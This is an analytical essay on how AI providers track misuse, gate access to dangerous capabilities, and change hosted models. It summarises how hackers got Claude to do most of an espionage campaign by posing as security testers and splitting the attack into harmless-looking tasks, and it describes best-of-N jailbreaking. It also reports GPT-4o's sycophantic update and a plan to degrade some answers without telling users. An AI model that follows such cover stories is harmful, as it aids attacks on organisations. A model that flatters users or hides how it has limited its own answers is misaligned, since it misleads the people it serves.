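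Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations. They were in several languages, and Anthropic already knew the subject of each. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower in practice because real conversations change and mix subjects more than invented ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough to repeat often.

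When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it removes some of the tool's privacy protections. It keeps small groups of conversations that it would otherwise drop, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts. A few authorised staff can then read flagged conversations. Clio therefore works without human readers in Anthropic's research on general use, but only partly so in its safety work.

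The safety runs found misuse that a filter checking one conversation at a time could not have found. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Other runs found accounts that used the same complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude.

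Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how worrying each conversation was and compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed across groups, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and they missed many translations of explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, so their comparison can't reveal mistakes that both systems make.

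Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it can find a network of spammers but not one person planning something terrible. It also can't prove that a kind of abuse isn't happening. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

### What tracking has caught, and when

The first large-scale experience came from GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), in under two years the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model. It had prepared mainly for threats such as political disinformation and malware, but it also had to deal with abuse it had given much less attention in its planning, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

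OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it worried about long misleading articles. A trial with a small number of customers showed that the limits had little effect on violations, and the company came to think short posts that make misleading content more popular might be the greater risk. This supports Shevlane's argument for keeping the ability to change course, since OpenAI could see its mistake and adjust its rules. It tells us less about prevention, because OpenAI gave no dates for individual cases and we can't tell how much spam went out before it acted.

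Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more dangerous case, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

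Anthropic eventually detected the hackers' sustained activity. At its peak, the operation ran at several actions per second, which no human team could match. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did not publish their dates. Tracking probably cut the campaign short, but it did not stop the hackers from getting started. Anthropic says their cover story worked for long enough to launch the attack.

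Detection also came late for many victims described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

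Another set of hackers, apparently linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, stole AI API keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key seem to come from the legitimate customer, so the provider has to notice unusual behaviour on that customer's account. In one break-in, the hackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Tracking that takes days or weeks is therefore unlikely to protect the first victim, though it can protect later ones.

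Anthropic found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models in this period. It says their safeguards greatly reduce the harm these models can do, though limited access to Mythos and undetected misuse could also help explain why it found none.

For a report, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But a count of bans can rise because abuse is increasing or because detection is improving, and nobody knows how many abusers Anthropic missed.

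All of this evidence comes from the providers. They hold the logs, choose which cases to publish and decide who was probably responsible. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report and that they are not typical of misuse. Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of a story. Microsoft, for example, separately described how the suspected Russian group stole data through hotel Wi-Fi, but only Anthropic's records show what the group did with Claude.

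### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The provider in the hacking cases found out late, but it did act. OpenAI had a warning eight months before the harm in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town, and did not pass it on.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and finally herself, DW reported. According to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system had detected her ChatGPT account the previous June. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not tell the police, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for a referral.

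The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the authorities about conversations describing gun violence, according to Fortune (2026). After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

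O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for police referrals in the preceding months. A user no longer has to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack to be referred, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

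The case raises the question of whether AI companies should have a *duty to warn*, an obligation to tell the police or a likely victim about a threat. The argument in favour is strong here because OpenAI's tracking had worked. Its staff had read the conversations and thought them serious enough to close the account. But the ban only removed the attacker from the service, and OpenAI could no longer monitor her through that account.

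The main argument against a broad duty is that it would affect many innocent people. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in 100,000 wrote something similarly disturbing in a year, the company would refer 5,000 people, nearly all of whom would never have attacked anyone. A visit from armed police can be dangerous, and people who fear one may stop talking about violent thoughts, even to those who could help. A low threshold also makes a private company a source of surveillance for governments, some of which punish people for much less than planning a murder.

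Even so, the original threshold seems to have been too high. Someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date and place. Referrals based on expert review of a small number of serious cases would cause far fewer mistakes than referrals based on automated flags. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented this attack, since that would have depended on what the police knew and did.

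### Customers who want to leave no records

Many businesses object to this storage even if they don't object to safety checks. They send AI models medical records, legal documents and unpublished research, and some must follow rules about who may see that data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that businesses may also have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts for each additional company that holds their data.

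Providers therefore offer some of them *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still allows storage when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the arrangement has never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans.

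Filters still work under zero data retention because they check each request as it arrives. A provider could also count an account's flags without keeping any text. But if an attack consists of harmless-looking steps, the provider has no earlier steps to compare each one with. Anthropic gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. The pattern is obvious to anyone who sees the requests together.

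In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and began keeping their requests and answers for 30 days. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic had predicted the change would be "unpopular with customers". In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related requests, but the records stay either in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem without seeing the text.

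Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which similarly lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. The two companies now offer a range of arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | When the provider's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for its strongest models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Through controlled access, for example after a flag |
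| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | Never, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Only if the customer shares it, apart from flagged images |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
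| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if classifiers flag it | After a flag |

OpenAI reserves the right to move a customer from zero data retention to one of the last two arrangements for particular models, after giving written notice. It can use Safety Retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Storing the records with the customer is a sensible compromise for a bank that worries about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. The bank's own security team gets the alert and knows whether the activity was authorised. It works less well if the people who receive the alert are responsible for the abuse. OpenAI still gets a signal in that case and can act on it, but its staff can't read the text to check whether the alarm was false. OpenAI also learns less about new methods of attack, which are a large part of the basis for its threat reports.

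These systems are too new for anyone to know how well they detect abuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible businesses can temporarily use its Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. A few months earlier, the company had argued that it needed stored records to detect the most serious misuse of these models. It still runs the real-time classifiers and may trust these customers more, but it is accepting a gap in its monitoring to keep their business.

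### The person behind the account

Tracking an account doesn't always mean tracking one person, because everyone who uses an app may share its maker's API key. Suppose 1,000 students use a study app and send 20 requests each. At the 2% flag rate from the earlier example, ordinary use produces about 400 flags. An abuser among the students would produce about four, too few to stand out. If the provider bans the key, it cuts off all 1,000 people, and the abuser can sign up for another app.

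OpenAI recommends optional user codes, which solve much of this problem by letting the provider count each user's flags separately without learning anyone's name, but some firms won't use them. The firm may also be better placed than the provider to act, because it may know who the user is and what they signed up to do. Under zero data retention, OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules.

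Cloud companies add another gap, since OpenAI can't see requests sent through Azure. Microsoft keeps those requests for up to 30 days, according to a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). An attacker who sends half of the steps through Azure and half through OpenAI's own API leaves part of the evidence with each company. The companies could share what they find about a suspect, as Anthropic says it does with industry partners, but one of them has to become suspicious first. Checking who customers are before giving them access avoids some of this investigation, at least for the capabilities that could do the most damage.

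## Who may use which capabilities, and who decides?

A provider can offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. Anyone can sign up for the standard version, but customers who want help with more dangerous work, such as writing a working attack on software, must prove who they are or wait for an invitation. AI companies designed these arrangements, and at first they alone chose whom to admit. In June 2026, the US government started choosing too. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and then asked OpenAI to limit a new model to customers the government had approved.

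### What a check can establish

Access comes in roughly four tiers:

| Tier | What the provider checks | What this establishes | What the provider still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | An email address or phone number, often a payment card | Someone controls the address and can pay | Who they are |
| Verified identity | A government document | A particular adult opened the account | What they want the model for |
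| Vetted organisation | The organisation's business and security | A real organisation has a plausible need | What each employee does with the access |
| Named partner | A working relationship with the provider | The partner has a reputation to lose | Whether an insider or a thief is using the account |

None of these checks shows what customers will do once they have access. A criminal can hold a valid passport, and an employee of a respectable security firm can sell the vulnerabilities they find.

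Identity checks also make it harder to come back after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with a second account, and they deter people who fear that the police could trace them. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggests comparing customers with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions, although a first-time offender won't be on any list.

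How much a check helps depends on how much more often defenders pass it than attackers do:

odds of an attacker after the check = odds before × (share of attackers who pass ÷ share of defenders who pass)

Suppose 10,000 people apply for looser safeguards, of whom 9,900 are defenders and 100 are attackers. If 90% of the defenders and 30% of the attackers pass, the provider admits 8,910 defenders and 30 attackers. Attackers make up about one in 300 of the people admitted, compared with one in 100 applicants, but the provider has turned away 990 defenders to keep out 70 attackers. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", and they accept that a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They think restrictions are justified when the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough, and the provider can target a particular capability.

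The 30 attackers who pass are also more dangerous than before, because their model now has weaker safeguards than the public's. A provider that loosens its filters after an identity check therefore has more reason to monitor those customers.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security professionals, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, it added higher tiers for people who could show they worked in cyber defence. The programme's premise, set out in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that this access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

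The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan and must pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check includes a government ID. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the programme in every region. Since 1 October 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy. The key protects verified accounts from theft, which matters because they are worth more to hackers than ordinary ones. Organisations go through a separate process.

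Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra, OpenAI's strongest model for cybersecurity. Customers need separate approval for Red, which loosens Astra's safeguards and makes their organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and works only from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed. Customers who use it with zero data retention also have to set up Private Safety Processing, so even the most trusted organisations remain under automated monitoring.

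The difference between the tiers matters a lot because Astra's standard safeguards stop nearly all proof-of-concept work. OpenAI said when it announced the safeguards in September that a small group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first and Blue customers would follow, but Blue customers were still waiting in November.

All customers in the programme may work only on systems they own, run or have explicit permission to test, though OpenAI usually can't tell from a request whose system it concerns. Filters can still block their requests or send them to another model, and the model can refuse.

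Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. The company once found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. It told those customers to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Project Glasswing, and one model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic lists the outside launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million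 in usage credits.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to build models with similar abilities before long, and some of them might take fewer precautions. After a month, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. That is a useful result if the figure is right, but it doesn't show how many flaws were repaired or how many the partners would have found with a publicly available model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet certain conditions first.

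On 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model under two names. Fable 5, which has broad classifiers, is for the general public. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of these safeguards. Existing Glasswing partners could upgrade to a version without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a programme to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

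Separating the safeguards by subject is sensible. A hospital researcher has to justify access to virology but doesn't need help with hacking, so a mistake in vetting that person exposes one dangerous capability instead of two. Separation also lets Anthropic extend one programme without loosening the other. The 30-day retention rule covered both versions at launch, so Glasswing partners' requests were still retained even though they faced fewer filters.

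### June and July 2026

The US government already had a voluntary process for reviewing new models when Anthropic released Fable 5. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government could vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that officials were still working out the details.

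Early in the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

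Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show a person's nationality, so a company with open sign-up could obey a rule about foreigners only by closing the service to everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials seemed to be worried about a jailbreak. The concern turned out to come from Amazon, a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

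Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but independent experts also criticised the order. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for it. The National reported that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern. The government may have had other evidence, but it didn't publish any that outsiders could assess.

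The administration turned next to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the administration wanted a restricted launch for GPT-5.6. The following day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

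Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that there were more than 100 and that their non-American staff could also use the model. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed offline for a few more days. This made some sense if officials trusted known customers more than they trusted filters. It also shows that nationality was no longer the real test, since a foreign employee of an approved organisation could use a model that an American outside those organisations could not.

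The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary coding more often. The company had also promised the government early access to its future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a "significant" amount of computing power. On 8 July, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

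### Did the White House approve releases?

In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was choosing which organisations could use new models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One person said that partner programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each participant. Another said this approval would be given through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve releases, that companies work with the government voluntarily, and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

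That is hard to accept as a description of June, when Anthropic closed its models under a binding order and, it says, reopened Mythos 5 after the government approved. The denial fits OpenAI's case better because the company agreed to a request. But it agreed two weeks after its main competitor had lost its best models overnight, and it described its first customers as ones the administration had approved. Whatever the legal position, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business. The claims about Gold Eagle are less certain because they come from unnamed people and the White House disputes them.

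The administration has since emphasised self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by independent board members. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a turn towards lighter regulation. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern how companies watch their models and don't settle who may use those models.

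Ordinary customers can therefore use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 again, while the less restricted versions are still available only through Daybreak and Glasswing. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of Glasswing's partners, including those abroad. Companies that want early access to new models have tried to join a government "trusted partner" programme, but people outside the administration don't understand how it works, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

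### Who loses when a few people decide

In 2022, Shevlane anticipated the main objection to controlling access through an API. If people can use a technology only through its developer, the developer decides who gets which capabilities. It may decide badly or in its own commercial interest, and it may not have to answer to anyone. The events of 2026 showed that a government can also take over these controls.

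Small firms have the least chance of early access. Nearly all of Glasswing's launch partners were large corporations, and only about 20 customers got GPT-5.6 Sol at first. There is a decent safety argument for starting with large companies, because fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But these companies compete with smaller ones, and having a better model a few weeks early can be a commercial advantage. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

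*Foreign users* depend on decisions made in a country where they can't vote. European governments were already seeking access to Mythos for their own security tests in May, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). After the June order, a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Nairobi had to consider that it might suddenly lose access to a model it relied on. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reported that companies would need contingency plans for this, and national "tech sovereignty" featured prominently at the G7 summit in June, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

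*Independent researchers* often lack an employer who can vouch for them. Individuals can get access through Daybreak Blue, an advantage over a list of invited partners, but they have to give up their anonymity. Some security researchers have good reasons to keep it, especially if they report flaws in a government's software. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free-speech group, argues that the constitutional right to speak anonymously covers people who use AI. Special access for auditors and academics could help, but someone would still have to decide who gets it.

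People from both American parties objected to the government's role. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were picking companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress said the arrangement amounted to a licensing regime and gave the president dangerous power over a valuable technology. Neil Chilson, a former official from Trump's first term, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had both supported the administration's earlier approach, saw it as significantly centralising control over computing. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that restrictions could end the country's lead over China.

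### Shevlane's two replies

Shevlane's first reply to the objection is that developers need not make these decisions alone. A government could set public standards for which capabilities a company may offer and to whom, as it does when it forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. An independent civil organisation could also set such standards, or a central body could host many developers' models and apply one set of rules to all of them.

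This remains a good answer in principle, but the US government took control in 2026 without setting such rules. Anthropic learned of the restriction on the day it took effect, from a letter that didn't explain what was wrong, and customers had no published criteria to meet. The company says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. The June order shows why such a law would have to come first. Because all access to a hosted model goes through its provider, whoever controls the provider can restrict access just as quickly whether or not there are public rules.

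Shevlane's second reply is that publishing a model wouldn't necessarily spread power. People who download the weights can use the model as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. They also may not benefit equally. He observes that if handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the ones with the authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't decide to put the boss under AI surveillance.

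That is convincing for surveillance, where the technology mainly helps those who already have authority, but less so for finding software flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small program needs no special authority to check their own code, and access to a strong model would help them directly. It would help an attacker just as directly, which is the case for keeping Mythos 5 restricted.

The second reply also leaves out what happens when someone withdraws access. Shevlane thought developers could use hosting to deny AI to repressive governments, but in June a government used it to deny a model to foreigners, and the provider had to comply. If Anthropic had published the weights, foreign users would still have had no say in American policy, but they would have kept the model, and nobody could have removed its safeguards for a favoured group alone. Those users, and anyone planning an attack,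 could also have removed the safeguards themselves.

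## How does hosting help a provider support and change a model, and can users tell?

When a hosted model develops a fault, the provider can fix it once for everyone. The provider can just as easily change the model for other reasons without telling anyone. Customers often can't be sure whether the model has changed, because they see only its answers, which vary between requests even when it hasn't. Statistical tests can detect some changes. They work best on open-weight models, because auditors can run a genuine copy for comparison.

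### One repair for every customer

A company that publishes a model's weights soon loses track of the copies. Some users never install a corrected version, some alter their copies, and their hardware and software vary. If a user reports a fault, the company may be unable to reproduce it. A provider that hosts the model has far fewer versions to maintain, and they run on machines that it or its partners control.

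A provider that hosts its model also has records of requests. Each answer from Anthropic's API carries an identifier, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A customer who receives a strange answer can quote the identifier, and engineers can use it to look for the request in their logs. This works less well for customers with zero data retention, because the provider doesn't keep the text.

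In April 2025, OpenAI had to repair ChatGPT quickly after an update to GPT-4o made it *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update went out on Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions given to a model before the user's first message. This removed much of the problem. On Monday, the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

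ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody could replace that many downloaded copies in a day. But hosting was also why the faulty update reached so many people in two days, before OpenAI understood what it had released. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because automated test results looked good and a small group of users had liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. One change in the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

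OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected people to notice little difference. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

### Three faults at the same time

Anthropic had a harder problem to diagnose in August 2025. Users began complaining about Claude's answers early that month, but at first the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual mix of praise and complaints. It began investigating late that month and found three separate faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail.

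| Fault | What happened | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long documents, and the answers got worse | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Fix released on 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from 25 August | Change reversed on 2 September |
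| Faulty choice of words | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, from late August | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The third fault shows how obscure these problems can be. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, parts of this calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had worked around a version of the problem in December 2024. In August, its engineers thought they had found the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. That bug came and went depending on what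 the chip had just done and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

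Privacy protections that many customers want slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers people were complaining about. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the delay this caused. The company's own quality tests also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

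Even with central hosting, the repair did not reach everyone at once. Anthropic released the fix for the first fault on 4 September. It finished installing the fix across its own service and Google's cloud on 16 September, and across Amazon's on 18 September. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, so one model name covers several systems that are meant to behave alike but occasionally differ.

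Customers could follow some of this on Anthropic's public status page. In an entry titled *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had identified the causes, and five days later it linked to the full explanation. Outsiders could see that something was wrong, and their reports helped, but they could hardly have worked out that three faults were overlapping, because that required comparing the complaints with a record of what Anthropic had changed and when.

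### Different answers under the same name

A provider can change what customers receive in at least four ways:

| Change | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Trains the model further and replaces its weights | The GPT-4o update |
| Changed filter or hidden instruction | Leaves the weights alone but changes what the model reads or which answers get through | A new line in a system prompt |
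| Cheaper variant | Runs the same model with less computation | Rounding the weights to fewer digits, known as *quantisation* |
| Substituted model | Has another model answer | Fallback to an Opus model when a classifier flags a request |

All of these can be legitimate. Quantisation often reduces quality only slightly, and a customer may prefer a faster answer to a slightly better one. This becomes a problem when customers don't know about the change, because they may blame their own prompts or software for the result.

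In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had got worse. A senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, confirmed that they were right. On 4 March, the company had reduced the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between steps and, unless the task needed more, 100 in final answers.

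Anthropic had tested that instruction internally for weeks and found no harm. When it later tested the prompt line by line on a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction.

None of this affected customers who used the model through the API. They write their own instructions and can choose the model's effort setting, while an app's maker makes those choices for its users. An app and an API can therefore give noticeably different answers even when both use the same weights.

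Anthropic wrote in the same report that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Whether that is true depends on what counts as degrading, because the company had deliberately lowered the default effort, and its own tests had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence but made waits much shorter. A message inside the tool told users about the change, and they could change the setting, though most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after users complained.

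### Dated versions and retirement

API customers can avoid some changes by requesting a dated version of a model. OpenAI, for example, has offered "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as well as plain "gpt-4o", a name it can point to newer versions. A firm that has tested its product with the dated version can keep using that version until the firm is ready to switch to a newer one.

Choosing a dated version of a model fixes its weights but doesn't guarantee the same answers, because the provider can still change the filters, chips and software around the model. All three of Anthropic's faults in 2025 occurred without any new version of the affected models, so choosing a dated version would not have protected a customer from the stray Thai characters.

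Providers also retire dated versions, since each one occupies expensive chips that could run a newer model. They normally publish a *retirement notice* with the date when requests to the old version will start to fail. This gives firms time to test a replacement, but it doesn't help if a government suddenly orders a model closed, as happened with Fable 5.

Researchers have a more lasting problem, because they can't repeat a study on a hosted model that has been retired. Suppose a team finds in 2024 that a hosted model gives the wrong drug dose in 12% of its answers. In 2026, another team repeats the study, but the model has been retired, so they use its successor and find errors in 7%. The new model may be better, or the first team may have made a mistake. Nobody outside the company can find out which, because they can't test the old model again. The first team can publish its prompts and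 the answers it received, which lets others check the marking but not try a new question or a different wording. With an open-weight model, the second team could download the old version and test it.

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was on general release for less than a week. It would be useful for research on how flattery affects people, but unless OpenAI gives them access, outsiders can study it only through conversations that users saved.

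### Fable 5's hidden limits

In these cases, the companies made mistakes or failed to explain what they had done. With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately weakened some answers and planned not to tell the people who received them.

The plan appeared in the *system card*, the 319-page safety document released with the model on 9 June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, reproduced the passage before Anthropic replaced it. It said that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, such as work on AI chip design or on the systems that prepare training data and run training across many machines. On biology and cybersecurity requests, users would see that another model was answering. On AI development requests, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

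The card named three methods that the company might use:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see.
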